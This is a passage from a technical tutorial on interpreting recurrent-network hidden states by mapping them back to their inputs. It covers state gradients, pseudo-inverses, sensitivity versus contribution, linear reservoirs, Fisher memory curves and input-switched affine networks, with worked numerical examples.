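# Interpreting the hidden states of recurrent networks by mapping them back to their inputs

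## What a recurrent state holds and how changes in it relate to changes in the inputs

A recurrent neural network is a machine-learning model for sequences, such as the words of a text or the samples of a sound recording. It reads one element at a time and after each one updates its hidden state, a fixed-length list of numbers. This list is all it carries to the next step, though some designs carry a second list as well. Anything the network retains about the first word of a document when it reaches the last must therefore be stored in the state. The design dates from the 1980s. Transformers, which compare the elements of a sequence with one another directly, later took over most language work, but the computation they need grows with the square of the sequence length, and recurrence has returned to language modelling in state-space models such as Mamba.

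The numbers in the state have no evident meaning. In *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*, Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) plotted every unit of one network as it processed reviews and could not tell at a glance what the traces meant. They add that earlier work on single units had found a few with a clear meaning and many without. The inputs, however, are words or measurements that a person can read. An input-space projection therefore expresses a state, or a direction in the space of possible states, as weights on past inputs or as a change in those inputs. More than one calculation fits that description, and they can give quite different answers for the same network.

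### The update rule in three kinds of network

Write $h_t$ for the hidden state after step $t$ and $x_t$ for the input at that step. In a language model $x_t$ is an embedding, the list of numbers that stands for a word or a piece of a word (a token). Every recurrent network then has the form

$$h_t = F(h_{t-1}, x_t).$$

In the simplest version, $F$ takes a weighted sum of the old state and the new input and squashes each coordinate into the range from −1 to 1 with the hyperbolic tangent:

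$$h_t = \tanh(W h_{t-1} + U x_t + b).$$

The network learns the weights $W$, $U$ and $b$ during training. *On the difficulty of training Recurrent Neural Networks* (Pascanu, Mikolov and Bengio, 2012) analyses the same network in a rearranged but equivalent form.

The LSTM (long short-term memory), which Hochreiter and Schmidhuber introduced in 1997, has a second vector, the cell state $c_t$:

$$c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot g_t, \qquad h_t = o_t \odot \tanh(c_t).$$

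The symbol $\odot$ means coordinate-by-coordinate multiplication of two vectors. The network computes four vectors from $x_t$ and $h_{t-1}$. Three of them, $f_t$, $i_t$ and $o_t$, are gates with entries between 0 and 1. They scale, respectively, what the cell keeps, what the network writes into it and what the network reads out. The fourth, $g_t$, is the candidate for new content.

A state-space model (SSM) drops the squashing function from the state update:

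$$h_t = \bar{A}(x_t)\, h_{t-1} + \bar{B}(x_t)\, x_t.$$

For given coefficients $\bar{A}$ and $\bar{B}$, this update is linear in the state. Earlier SSMs such as S4 use the same coefficients at every step. Mamba is a selective SSM, meaning that it computes them from the input, so they act much like gates.

### From one step to many

A Jacobian is the matrix of partial derivatives of one vector with respect to another. Each step has two of them: the recurrent Jacobian $R_t$, the derivative of $h_t$ with respect to $h_{t-1}$, and the input Jacobian $B_t$, the derivative of $h_t$ with respect to $x_t$. Rows belong to state coordinates, columns to the coordinates of whatever changes. If the previous state shifts by a small amount $\delta h_{t-1}$ and the input by $\delta x_t$, the new state shifts by

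$$\delta h_t \approx R_t\, \delta h_{t-1} + B_t\, \delta x_t.$$

For the tanh network, $R_t = D_t W$ and $B_t = D_t U$, where $D_t$ is the diagonal matrix with entries $1 - h_{t,i}^2$, the slopes of the tanh at the current state. In a selective SSM, $R_t$ is $\bar{A}(x_t)$, but $B_t$ is more than $\bar{B}(x_t)$ because a change in $x_t$ also changes the coefficients $\bar{A}$ and $\bar{B}$. Some methods ignore this second effect and treat the coefficients as constants, a convention known as frozen gates.

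The shift $\delta h_{t-1}$ has causes of its own, one step further back. Substituting the same formula for it gives

$$\delta h_t \approx R_t R_{t-1}\, \delta h_{t-2} + R_t B_{t-1}\, \delta x_{t-1} + B_t\, \delta x_t,$$

and repeating the substitution down to a fixed starting state $h_0$ leaves only changes in inputs:

$$\delta h_t \approx \sum_{s=1}^{t} G_{t,s}\, \delta x_s, \qquad G_{t,s} = R_t R_{t-1} \cdots R_{s+1} B_s.$$

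$G_{t,s}$ is the state gradient, the derivative of $h_t$ with respect to the earlier input $x_s$. The formula follows from the chain rule, since $x_s$ affects the state through $B_s$ and each later step multiplies that effect by its own $R$. For $s = t$ there are no later steps, so $G_{t,t} = B_t$. In an LSTM, an input can reach $h_t$ through the cell state alone, so the product is correct only if $h$ stands for the hidden state and cell state stacked into one vector.

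Linearisation replaces $F$ with its first-order approximation, as above. The expansion point is the state and input at which one takes the derivatives. Above, we used the network's actual run, but other expansion points can also be useful. The approximation is accurate for small changes. It is exact for changes of any size when the update is linear with constant coefficients, which makes such a network a convenient example.

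Take a state with two coordinates, a single number as input at each step, $h_0 = 0$, and

$$h_t = \begin{pmatrix} 0.9 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix} h_{t-1} + \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix} x_t.$$

Both coordinates add up the inputs, but the first keeps nine tenths of its value from one step to the next and the second only half. After three steps

$$h_3 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.81 \\ 0.25 \end{pmatrix} x_1 + \begin{pmatrix} 0.9 \\ 0.5 \end{pmatrix} x_2 + \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix} x_3 .$$

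Placed side by side, the three columns form a $2 \times 3$ matrix $G$ that maps the list of all inputs to the state. *WaveSSM* (Solozabal, Bojkovic and colleagues, 2026) builds the same matrix for a linear SSM of any size, with one column per time step.

$G_{t,s}$ contains one recurrent Jacobian for every step between $s$ and $t$, so it behaves rather like a long product of numbers, which shrinks towards zero or explodes unless the factors stay close to 1. In the example, twenty further steps leave 12% of an input's effect on the first coordinate and about a millionth of its effect on the second. With 1.1 in place of 0.9, the effect on the first would have grown almost sevenfold. Influence vanishes for certain if the largest singular value of every $R_t$ (the most the matrix can stretch a vector) stays under some fixed bound below 1. Pascanu and colleagues state a version of this condition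 with the largest eigenvalue of $W$, but the inequality they rely on requires the largest singular value, as in *On orthogonality and learning recurrent networks with long term dependencies* (2017), because a matrix with small eigenvalues can still stretch some vectors considerably before they fade. If the Jacobian is the same at every step, one eigenvalue above 1 in absolute value is enough to make the product explode, which is the criterion in *Recurrent Highway Networks* (2016).

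### Two ways of mapping back

One way to trace the first coordinate of $h_3$ to the inputs is to compute its sensitivity to each input, meaning how much it would move per small change in that input. For any direction $v$ in state space, the sensitivities are the entries of $G^{\top} v$. Here $v = (1, 0)$, and the sensitivities to the three inputs are 0.81, 0.9 and 1. This takes little computation, because the software that trains networks computes $G^{\top} v$ in a single backward pass without building $G$.

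The other option is to ask for a change in the inputs that would produce a given change in the state, say a rise of 1 in the first coordinate and none in the second. Many input changes would do it. The natural pick is the smallest, in the sense of the least sum of squares. Any part of $\delta x$ at right angles to all the rows of $G$ does nothing to the state and only adds length, so the smallest solution must be a combination of the rows, $\delta x = G^{\top}\lambda$. Inserting this in $G\,\delta x = \delta h$ and solving for $\lambda$ gives

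$$\delta x = G^{\top}(G G^{\top})^{-1}\, \delta h = G^{+}\, \delta h .$$

The matrix $G^{+}$ is the pseudo-inverse of $G$, and the formula assumes that no row of $G$ is a linear combination of the others. For the rise of 1 in the first coordinate alone, $G^{+}$ returns about (1.28, 0.70, −0.67).

The pseudo-inverse lowers the last input, $x_3$, even though that input has the highest sensitivity of the three. Raising $x_3$ increases both coordinates equally, whereas most of what $x_1$ added to the second coordinate has already decayed. Raising the first coordinate alone therefore requires raising the early inputs and lowering the last one to cancel their effect on the second coordinate. If the second coordinate is also allowed to change, the smallest change to the inputs is proportional to the sensitivities, with a length of 0.64 instead of 1.61.

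| Quantity | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ | Effect on $h_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity of the first coordinate | 0.81 | 0.90 | 1.00 | |
| Smallest change that raises it by 1, second coordinate free | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.41 | (1, 0.67) |
| Smallest change that raises it by 1, second coordinate fixed | 1.28 | 0.70 | −0.67 | (1, 0) |
| A change without effect | 1.00 | −1.40 | 0.45 | (0, 0) |

The singular value decomposition shows how the transpose and the pseudo-inverse differ. It writes any matrix as $G = U \Sigma V^{\top}$, where the columns of $V$ are perpendicular directions in input space, the columns of $U$ are perpendicular directions in state space, and the diagonal matrix $\Sigma$ holds the singular values, one gain for each pair of directions. In the example the gains are 1.91 and 0.37. The larger gain applies to raising all three inputs together, in the proportions (0.42, 0.54, 0.73),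 and the smaller to raising the first two while lowering the last, in the proportions (0.71, 0.30, −0.63). The transpose multiplies by these gains and the pseudo-inverse divides by them, so a direction that contributes little to the transposed map can dominate the pseudo-inverse. When a gain is close to zero, dividing by it produces input changes far outside the range where the linearisation is valid. The usual remedy is to discard the smallest singular values.

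*State Gradients for RNN Memory Analysis* (Verwimp, Van hamme and colleagues, 2018) applies the decomposition to average state gradients of an LSTM language model. It treats the input directions with the largest gains as those the state retains best, so it measures how sensitive the state is to its inputs. Finding which change of words could produce a particular state would require the pseudo-inverse.

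Directions with a gain of zero make up the null space of $G$. In the example, it consists of the multiples of (1, −1.4, 0.45). Adding any of these to the three inputs leaves $h_3$ unchanged, so nobody can recover three arbitrary inputs from $h_3$ alone. Such a direction must exist whenever the inputs contain more numbers than the state. Verwimp and colleagues' network has 64 numbers per word and a cell state of 256, so five words supply 320 numbers, and at least 64 independent directions of change leave the linearised cell state unchanged.

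This limit applies to inputs that can take any value, but text inputs can take only certain values. If each input in the example could only be 0 or 1, all eight possible sequences would lead to different states, since no two of them differ by a multiple of (1, −1.4, 0.45). A decoder restricted to inputs that can occur may therefore recover a sequence that the pseudo-inverse cannot.

Inputs can sometimes be recovered from a state that adds them together. Solozabal and colleagues argue that SSMs in the HiPPO tradition, whose coordinates summarise the whole input history as a combination of polynomials, cannot keep two stretches of input apart, because both enter through the same weights and end up superimposed. They tested models on a noise signal of 4,000 samples in which markers picked out between 2 and 20 windows to retrieve and combine. Their own model, in which each coordinate responds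 to a limited stretch of time, made roughly a tenth of S4's error. This is fair evidence that mixing makes retrieval hard in practice. But the example network also mixes its inputs, and both are still fully recoverable after two steps. The difference between the two coordinates of $h_2$ is $0.4\,x_1$, which gives $x_1$ and then $x_2$. Recovery fails when the inputs outnumber the coordinates, and it becomes sensitive to small errors when the columns of $G$ are nearly parallel.

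### Sensitivity and contribution

The example has not yet used the values of the inputs. Let them be 3, 1 and 0.5. The first coordinate of $h_3$ is then 2.43 + 0.90 + 0.50 = 3.83, where the three terms are the contributions of the three inputs, in order. The first input contributes most, although the state is least sensitive to it. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this difference with two investments, one that returns 1.05 times the stake and another that returns ten times. An extra dollar earns more in the second. But if someone put 100,000 dollars into the first and 1,000 into the second, the first accounts for 105,000 dollars of the final capital and the second for 10,000.

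*Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022) points out that sensitivity is measured in units of output per unit of input, while contribution is measured in units of output. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2017) gives the example of an image classifier, where sensitivity concerns what would make a picture more or less of a car and contribution concerns what makes it a car. Much of this literature uses "attribution" or "relevance" for contribution, and sometimes for both quantities.

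Contributions also depend on information about the inputs that the state does not contain. If we add the change that has no effect on the state to the inputs above, they become 4, −0.4 and 0.95. The state is exactly the same as before, but the contributions to its first coordinate are now 3.24, −0.36 and 0.95, so the second input's contribution has changed from positive to negative. The state and the weights are therefore enough to compute sensitivities for this network, but not contributions.

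The state of a nonlinear network can't be split into a sum with one term per input, and an input's contribution has to be measured by comparing the actual state with the state under some other input. Ancona and colleagues prove that the methods they study for dividing an output among its inputs all give the same result when the model is linear. When it is nonlinear, the methods can give different results, and none of them correctly predicts the effect of removing every possible group of inputs. One score per input can't represent effects that two inputs have only in combination, and gates produce many such effects because they multiply one function of the input by another.

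Sensitivity also has a weakness in nonlinear networks, because it can be close to zero for an input that determined the state. Consider a single unit with $h_t = \tanh(3h_{t-1} + x_t)$ that starts from zero and receives a nonzero input only at the first step. If that input is 2, the state settles at about 0.995, and if it is −2, the state settles at about −0.995. The first input therefore determines where the state settles. But the tanh is almost flat near these values, so each further step multiplies the gradient by about 0.03, and after ten steps the derivative of the state with respect to $x_1$ is below $10^{-12}$.

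Pascanu and colleagues write that, in general, when the product of Jacobians goes to zero, the state is close to an attractor, which the network would have reached from anywhere in the neighbourhood. They conclude that the later state does not depend on the earlier one, but this is true only of small changes. A vanishing $G_{t,s}$ can mean either that the network has lost an input or that it has stored the input so firmly that a small change makes no difference. The contribution of $x_1$ distinguishes these cases, but its size depends on the reference input. It is 0.995 against an input of 0, which leaves the state at 0 permanently, and 1.99 against an input of −2.

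Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, checked the distinction on a system with known equations. They trained a network to forecast the Lorenz-63 system, three equations whose solutions are chaotic, and used those equations to derive the correct sensitivity and contribution at each point. Methods from different families measured different things, so two of them can disagree without either being wrong. The network's sensitivities and contributions were also sometimes furthest from the physical ones in the regions where it forecast best. Their network is not recurrent and has three inputs, so the size of these effects is little guide to their size in a language model. But the network maps a state to a later state, as $F$ does when applied many times, and its good predictions did not guarantee correct derivatives.

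### The input of a layer and the input of the model

The discussion above treats the input $x_s$ as the word at position $s$. That is right for a network with one recurrent layer, such as Verwimp and colleagues' LSTM. Most current models stack several layers, each of which takes the output of the layer below as its input. The networks that Solozabal and colleagues trained on long sequences have six. In every layer above the first, the input at position $s$ is already a summary of all the tokens up to $s$.

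A second layer on top of the example shows how misleading this can be. Let its input $u_t$ be the first coordinate of $h_t$, and let its own state be a single number, $k_t = 0.5\,k_{t-1} + u_t$. The sensitivities of $k_3$ to the layer's inputs $u_1$, $u_2$ and $u_3$ are 0.25, 0.5 and 1, which looks like a strong recency bias, a heavier dependence on recent inputs than on earlier ones. But $u_2$ contains $0.9\,x_1$ and $u_3$ contains $0.81\,x_1$. Adding up the routes from each original input to $k_3$ gives 1.51 for $x_1$, 1.4 for $x_2$ and 1 for $x_3$, and the order is reversed. In general one has to carry the chain rule down through every layer,

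$$\frac{\partial k_t}{\partial x_s} = \sum_{r=s}^{t} \frac{\partial k_t}{\partial u_r}\, \frac{\partial u_r}{\partial x_s},$$

and a study that stops at $\partial k_t / \partial u_r$ has measured how one layer uses positions, which may or may not resemble how the model uses words.

Even in the lowest layer of a language model, the derivative of the state is taken with respect to a word's embedding rather than the word itself, and a slightly changed embedding usually doesn't correspond to any word. Replacing one word with another changes the embedding by a large amount, so the linear approximation may predict the effect on the state poorly.

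## Networks whose state is exactly a sum of input contributions

In some recurrent networks, the state is exactly a sum with one term per past input, sometimes with an extra term for the biases. This holds for inputs of any size and can be derived from the update rule, so it needs no measurement. The simplest of these networks are linear with constant weights. Others let each input select the weights, or use piecewise-linear units. In the more capable designs, an input's term also depends on other inputs, so it no longer reflects that input alone.

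### Linear reservoirs

In reservoir computing, the designer draws the recurrent and input weights at random and leaves them fixed. Training adjusts only a readout, the weights that turn the state into an output. The fixed recurrent part is the reservoir. If it is linear and reads one number per step, its update is

$$h_t = W h_{t-1} + w\,x_t,$$

where $W$ is an $n \times n$ matrix and $w$ a list of $n$ input weights. The two-coordinate example of the previous section has this form. Repeated substitution gives

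$$h_t = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} W^k w\, x_{t-k},$$

which converges for bounded inputs if every eigenvalue of $W$ is below 1 in absolute value. An input that arrived $k$ steps ago contributes $W^k w$ times its value. The weight depends on the input's age and on nothing else.

The sum has infinitely many terms and the state only $n$ numbers. Verzelli, Alippi and colleagues (2021), in *Input-to-State Representation in Linear Reservoirs Dynamics*, work out how the history fits into them. They use the Cayley–Hamilton theorem, by which every square matrix satisfies its own characteristic equation. The $n$-th power of $W$ is therefore a combination of the lower powers, and so is every power above it:

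$$W^k = \sum_{j=0}^{n-1} \varphi^{(k)}_j\, W^j .$$

Substituting this and collecting terms gives

$$h_t = C e_t, \qquad C = \begin{pmatrix} w & Ww & \cdots & W^{n-1}w \end{pmatrix}, \qquad e_{t,j} = x_{t-j} + \sum_{k=n}^{\infty} \varphi^{(k)}_j\, x_{t-k}.$$

The matrix $C$, which control theorists call the controllability matrix, depends only on the weights. The vector $e_t$ encodes the input history and has $n$ entries, numbered from 0. When $k < n$, the power $W^k$ is already on the list and needs no rewriting, so each of the latest $n$ inputs enters only one entry of $e_t$, with coefficient 1. Inputs from $n$ or more steps ago have no entry of their own and must be spread over the existing ones.

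In the example, $W$ has 0.9 and 0.5 on its diagonal, and $W^2 = 1.4\,W - 0.45\,I$. After three steps the encoded inputs are

$$e_0 = x_3 - 0.45\,x_1, \qquad e_1 = x_2 + 1.4\,x_1 .$$

The numbers 1.4 and 0.45 already appeared in (1, −1.4, 0.45), the change of inputs that left the state unchanged. The characteristic polynomial of $W$ always gives such a change. It also follows that "unmixed" describes the latest inputs' own coefficients and doesn't guarantee that those inputs can be read off the state. Here $x_1$ has a larger weight in $e_1$ than $x_2$ does, even though that entry belongs to $x_2$.

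The vector $e_t$ is itself a possible input sequence. The inputs 3, 1 and 0.5 give $e_1 = 5.2$ and $e_0 = -0.85$, and a network that starts from zero and receives 5.2 and then −0.85 reaches the same state, (3.83, 1.75). The pseudo-inverse returns a third sequence, 2.42, 1.81 and 0.24, which also produces this state. All three sequences account for the state exactly, but the actual inputs were 3, 1 and 0.5.

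How badly old inputs interfere depends on the wiring. In a delay line each unit passes its value to the next one, the input enters at the first unit, and the last unit's value drops out. Then $W^n = 0$, the matrix $C$ is the identity, and the state is simply a list of the latest $n$ inputs. Closing the chain into a ring and multiplying each connection by $\rho < 1$ gives

$$e_{t,j} = x_{t-j} + \rho^{n} x_{t-j-n} + \rho^{2n} x_{t-j-2n} + \dots$$

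Each input now shares its entry only with inputs that are older by a whole number of trips round the ring. For 100 units and $\rho = 0.99$, the input from one trip earlier still has a weight of 0.37. Lowering $\rho$ to 0.9 reduces this to about 0.00003, but the input from 99 steps ago then has a similarly small weight, because the columns of $C$ shrink by a factor of $\rho$ per step. The choice of $\rho$ is therefore a trade-off between keeping recent inputs free of interference and retaining distant ones. The input weights must also not repeat periodically around the ring, or some columns of $C$ become multiples of each other.

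Verzelli and colleagues compared these designs with random reservoirs and with random symmetric ones. They fed noise to networks of 100 units, trained a readout on 1,000 steps to reproduce the input from a given number of steps earlier, and tested it on 500 more. The random and symmetric reservoirs lost accuracy quickly as the delay grew. The ring's accuracy stayed almost constant up to a delay of 100 steps and then dropped abruptly. The ranks they computed for $C$ fit this pattern, with the ring's the highest and the symmetric reservoir's the lowest. A rank below $n$ means that some differences between input histories do not affect the state, and in their calculations these were mostly differences in the distant past. They concluded that a ring encodes its input most richly.

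Ballarin, Grigoryeva and Ortega (2023), in *Memory of recurrent networks*, dispute the reported ranks of $C$. They study memory capacity, which is the sum, over all delays, of the share of the delayed input's variance that the best linear readout can recover from the state. For white-noise inputs, this capacity equals the rank of $C$. If the designer draws all weights independently from distributions in which no single value has positive probability, $C$ has full rank with probability 1. Almost every linear reservoir then has a capacity of exactly $n$, which no wiring can exceed. Ballarin and colleagues attribute the deficits reported in the literature, including those in Verzelli and colleagues' work, to numerical error.

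This is plausible because the columns of $C$ shrink so much. In a random reservoir of 1,000 units whose largest eigenvalue is about 0.9, the last column is about $10^{-46}$ times as long as the first. Ordinary floating-point numbers have about 16 significant digits, so a program that counts independent columns treats the last ones as zero. Verzelli and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that their null space is the one a computer detects at its own precision. Simulation can also overestimate memory capacity. The usual estimate is biased upwards by $n$ divided by the number of usable samples, which for 100 units and 1,000 samples adds at least 0.1 at every delay, even where the state retains almost nothing. Ballarin and colleagues avoid both errors with an algorithm that orthogonalises the columns as it goes along, and their curves agree with the theory.

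The algebra supports them, but a readout cannot use a direction of size $10^{-46}$ either, so the computed ranks are closer than the true ones to what a real network can exploit. Full total capacity also doesn't determine which inputs the state retains. The example network has the full capacity of 2: 0.80 for the latest input, 0.20 for the one before, 0.13 and 0.12 for the next two, and so on. About half of the total belongs to inputs older than the latest two. A delay line of two units has the same total but recovers exactly the latest two inputs.

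### Recovering inputs from a noisy state

A limit that does not depend on the precision of a computer requires a model of noise. Ganguli, Huh and Sompolinsky (2008), in *Memory traces in dynamical systems*, add independent random noise to the units at every step and ask how much information about an input from $k$ steps ago survives. Their measure is Fisher information, which describes how sharply the probability distribution of the state changes when that input changes. Its inverse is the lowest variance that an unbiased estimate of the input can have if all the other inputs are known. For Gaussian noise of variance 1 in each unit, it is

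$$J(k) = (W^k w)^{\top} N^{-1}\, W^k w, \qquad N = \sum_{j=0}^{\infty} W^j (W^j)^{\top}.$$

Here $W^k w$ is the state gradient for an input of age $k$, and $N$ is the covariance of the noise accumulated in the state. $J(k)$ is therefore a sensitivity in units of noise. As a function of $k$, it is called the Fisher memory curve.

Ganguli and colleagues prove that the curve can add up to no more than the number of units, $n$, for input weights of length 1. A short argument gives the same bound. The total is

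$$\sum_{k} J(k) = \operatorname{tr}\Big( N^{-1} \sum_k W^k w\, w^{\top} (W^k)^{\top} \Big).$$

The noise enters in every direction and the signal only along $w$, so the matrix in the sum is no larger than $N$ in any direction, and the trace is at most $n$, the trace of the identity matrix. Memory capacity has the same form, but the signal's covariance replaces $N$, so the two matrices cancel and the trace is exactly $n$. This is how Ballarin and colleagues obtain full memory.

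Most familiar designs fall far short of the bound. A matrix is normal if it has a complete set of perpendicular eigenvectors, as symmetric matrices and the ring do. Every normal network has a total Fisher memory of exactly 1, so a ring of 1,000 units has no more than a single unit. Along an eigenvector with eigenvalue $\lambda$, the squared signal from an input $k$ steps old fades as $|\lambda|^{2k}$, while the noise builds up to a variance of $1/(1-|\lambda|^2)$. Their ratio, $|\lambda|^{2k}(1-|\lambda|^2)$, sums to 1 over all ages for any $\lambda$, because slower forgetting preserves noise as well as old inputs. The ring's Fisher memory curve does not reflect the mixing between inputs one trip around the ring apart, since Fisher information for one input treats the others as known. The ring's results can therefore differ sharply between this measure and a test in which the other inputs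 are unknown.

To come close to $n$, Ganguli and colleagues show, the network must contain a hidden feedforward chain that amplifies the signal for a time of order $n$, and the input must enter at the right place. Amplification helps because it raises the signal above the noise that later units add. In a plain chain where each connection multiplies by $g$, the unit that holds an input of age $k$ has collected noise from itself and the $k$ units before it, so

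$$J(k) = \frac{g^{2k}}{1 + g^2 + \dots + g^{2k}} .$$

For 100 units, the total is about 2.4 with $g = 0.9$, 5.2 with $g = 1$ and 19 with $g = 1.1$. According to Ganguli's slides for a talk at KITP, a physics institute in Santa Barbara, the total generally stays bounded for a gain below 1, grows with the logarithm of the number of units at 1, and grows in proportion to the number of units above 1. The eigenvalues of such a chain are all zero, so they don't reveal its memory.

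A gain of 1.1 over 99 connections multiplies an input by more than 12,000, and real units may not be able to represent values that large. If the units saturate, the total cannot exceed about $\sqrt{n}$.

A linear network's memory also depends on the statistics of its input. Ganguli and Sompolinsky, in *Short-term memory in neuronal networks through dynamical compressed sensing*, note that for Gaussian inputs this memory lasts no more time steps than the network has units. For sparse inputs, which are zero most of the time, they treat the state as a set of compressed measurements of the history. Compressed sensing can recover a sparse signal with more entries than there are measurements because most of the histories that would fit the state cannot occur, which is also why binary inputs were recoverable in the previous section. Qin and Sharpee, in *Understanding Memory in Neural Networks through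 Fisher Information Diffusion*, later extend the Fisher approach beyond linear networks by deriving an operator for the flow of information between groups of units in general recurrent networks.

### A separate matrix for each character

A linear network with constant weights is easy to account for and poor at modelling text. Foerster, Gilmer and colleagues (2017), in *Input Switched Affine Networks*, trained one to predict the next character of Text8, a body of Wikipedia text that uses only the 26 letters and the space. It needed 3.1 bits per character at any size, where fewer bits mean better predictions. A Naive Bayes model, which simply multiplies one factor per earlier character, needed 3.3. Their own design, the input-switched affine network (ISAN), got down to 1.58 with one change to the update:

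$$h_t = W_{x_t} h_{t-1} + b_{x_t}.$$

Each character has its own matrix and bias vector, and the network applies the pair for the current character without a squashing function. Selective SSMs also have coefficients that depend on the input, but they compute them from a continuous embedding instead of looking them up in a table of matrices.

Unrolling the update gives the state as a sum over positions,

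$$h_t = \sum_{s=0}^{t} W_{x_t} W_{x_{t-1}} \cdots W_{x_{s+1}}\, b_{x_s},$$

where $b_{x_0}$ stands for the learned starting state and the product is the identity for $s = t$. The network's scores for the next character, called logits, are a linear function of the state, $W_{ro} h_t + b_{ro}$. They split in the same way, into $b_{ro}$ and one term per position:

$$\kappa_s^t = W_{ro}\, W_{x_t} \cdots W_{x_{s+1}}\, b_{x_s}.$$

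Foerster and colleagues analysed a Text8 model with 216 hidden units, 27 matrices and about 1.27 million parameters. In one example, the model has read "annual reve", and the next letter could be "n", for "revenue", or "r", for "reverse". The terms from "reve" and the space before it favour "r", but adding the terms from "annual" and its leading space makes "n" more likely than "r". Because a term does not depend on earlier characters, leaving out the terms from "annual" and its leading space gives the logits the network would produce if it started from an all-zero state and read only the space and "reve".

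The terms for a word's letters also add up to a term for the word, because the letters' matrices and biases combine into a single matrix and a single bias. In one sentence, "was" and "higher" had large terms when the model predicted the letters of "than", and leaving out "higher" as well as "was" made the prediction much less confident.

On average, the size of $\kappa_s^t$ decays exponentially with distance, quickly over the first ten or so characters and more slowly after that. Foerster and colleagues suggest that the fast decay occurs within words and the slow decay across words and sentences. When they kept only the most recent terms, predictions improved rapidly as they increased the number of terms to about ten, and hardly at all beyond that. The two measurements agree, but both are averages. In the example, the terms of "annual" decided the outcome even though they lie at least five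 characters back.

#### What a term leaves out

The product in $\kappa_s^t$ contains the matrix of every later character, so a character's term depends on both that character and everything after it. Foerster and colleagues set all terms to zero except those of the spaces, and the model's cross-entropy was still below 1 bit per character more than three letters into a word. A space has the same bias vector wherever it occurs, so any information these terms contain about the letters of the current word must have come from those letters' matrices.

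A character can thus matter greatly even if its term is zero. For example, a network might have a state that is a single number, starting at 0, and two characters: "a", with matrix 0.5 and bias 1, and "z", with matrix −1 and bias 0. After the network reads "az", the state is −1. The term of "a" is −1 and the term of "z" is 0, but without "z" the state would have been +1.

The split is also not unique. Suppose we add 1 to the state throughout and adjust the biases to keep the outputs the same. The bias of "a" becomes 1.5, that of "z" becomes 2, the starting state is 1, and the readout subtracts 1 at the end. For "az", the terms are now −1.5 for "a", 2 for "z" and −0.5 for the starting state, and with the readout's −1 the total is still −1. Two networks with identical outputs on every text can therefore have quite different terms for the same characters. The linear reservoir doesn't have this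 freedom because an input of zero must contribute nothing, and there is no equivalent of a zero input among characters.

The sum is still exact, which has practical uses. An ISAN's state can be expressed in new coordinates without changing the network, which is not possible in most recurrent networks because their squashing function acts on each coordinate separately. Foerster and colleagues used such a change of coordinates to separate the 27 directions that the readout uses from the 189 that it ignores. In the 27 directions, the bias vectors of vowels and consonants form two groups. In the other 189, the length of a character's bias vector varies with how rare the character is.

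They also trained a smaller ISAN, with 35 units, to track the nesting depth of two kinds of brackets, up to a depth of 5, and to report it one step late. In a suitable coordinate system, 12 of the state's 35 coordinates hold the delayed answer, 12 hold the current depths, and the other 11 have no noticeable effect. An opening bracket shifts the counter for its own kind along by one position, like a delay line, and leaves the other counter unchanged. This analysis explains the network's complete computation, though the task has a known and simple solution.

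#### The price in performance

On Text8, the comparison with ordinary networks depends on size. The figures are bits per character for a given parameter limit, and those for the other networks come from earlier work by Collins and colleagues. The GRU is a gated network similar to the LSTM.

| Parameter limit | ISAN | LSTM | GRU | Simple recurrent network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80,000 | 1.92 | 1.85 | 1.83 | 1.88 |
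| 320,000 | 1.71 | 1.68 | 1.66 | 1.69 |
| 1.28 million | 1.58 | 1.59 | 1.59 | 1.59 |

The ISAN predicts worse at the smaller sizes and equally well at the largest, but this parity does not hold on harder data. On the Billion Word Benchmark, a large collection of text with a full range of characters, the best ISAN with 41 million parameters reached 1.36 bits per character, against 1.1 for an LSTM with 44 million. When Foerster and colleagues recoded Text8 in pairs of characters, the ISAN reached 3.55 bits per pair, against 3.4 for an LSTM of the same size. A pair code has 729 symbols, and each needs its own matrix, so for a fixed number of parameters the matrices have to be small. A vocabulary of tens of thousands of words would make the problem much worse. The full-size ISAN is good evidence that exact accounting is compatible with competitive predictions on a small alphabet, but these results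 do not show the same for larger ones.

### Units that are linear in pieces

Another approach uses networks with ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero and leave positive ones unchanged, so each unit is linear on either side of zero. Balestriero and Baraniuk (2018) showed that many deep networks are compositions of max-affine spline operators, in which each output is the largest of several affine functions (linear functions plus a constant). A ReLU is the simplest case, the larger of 0 and its input. In 2019, Baraniuk, Wang and Balestriero extended the analysis to recurrent networks in *A Max-Affine Spline Perspective of Recurrent Neural Networks*, proving that a recurrent network with piecewise affine and convex units is, as a whole, a piecewise affine function of its input sequence.

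To see why, write the update as

$$h_t = \mathrm{ReLU}(W h_{t-1} + U x_t + b) = Q_t\,(W h_{t-1} + U x_t + b),$$

where $Q_t$ is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each unit that is on and a 0 for each unit that is off. As long as no unit switches, the matrices $Q_t$ are constant and the network is linear apart from its biases. For a network that starts from zero,

$$h_t = \sum_{s=1}^{t} G_{t,s}\, x_s + \beta_t, \qquad G_{t,s} = Q_t W \cdots Q_{s+1} W\, Q_s U,$$

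where $\beta_t$ collects everything that the biases have added along the way. The slope $G_{t,s}$ is the state gradient, and the first-order approximation has become an identity. Each pattern of on and off units belongs to one region of input space, and within that region the identity holds for changes of any size.

Consider two units that start from zero and read one number per step:

$$h_{t,1} = \mathrm{ReLU}(0.5\,h_{t-1,1} - h_{t-1,2} + x_t), \qquad h_{t,2} = \mathrm{ReLU}(0.5\,h_{t-1,2} + x_t - 1).$$

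For the inputs 2 and 3, the state is (2, 1) after the first step and (3, 2.5) after the second. All units are on at both steps. The first input reaches the first unit of $h_2$ along two paths, directly with a weight of 0.5 and through the second unit with a weight of −1, so its slope is −0.5. The slope for the second input is 1. The second unit's bias of −1 is also multiplied by the weight of −1, so it contributes +1. These contributions add up to $-0.5 \times 2 + 1 \times 3 + 1 = 3$, which is the unit's actual value.

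If the first input is below 1, the second unit is off at step 1. This removes the second path and the bias that came through it, so the slope for the first input becomes +0.5. The table shows the first unit of $h_2$ on both sides of that boundary, with the second input fixed at 3. The last column gives the difference between the unit's value and its value when the first input is 0.

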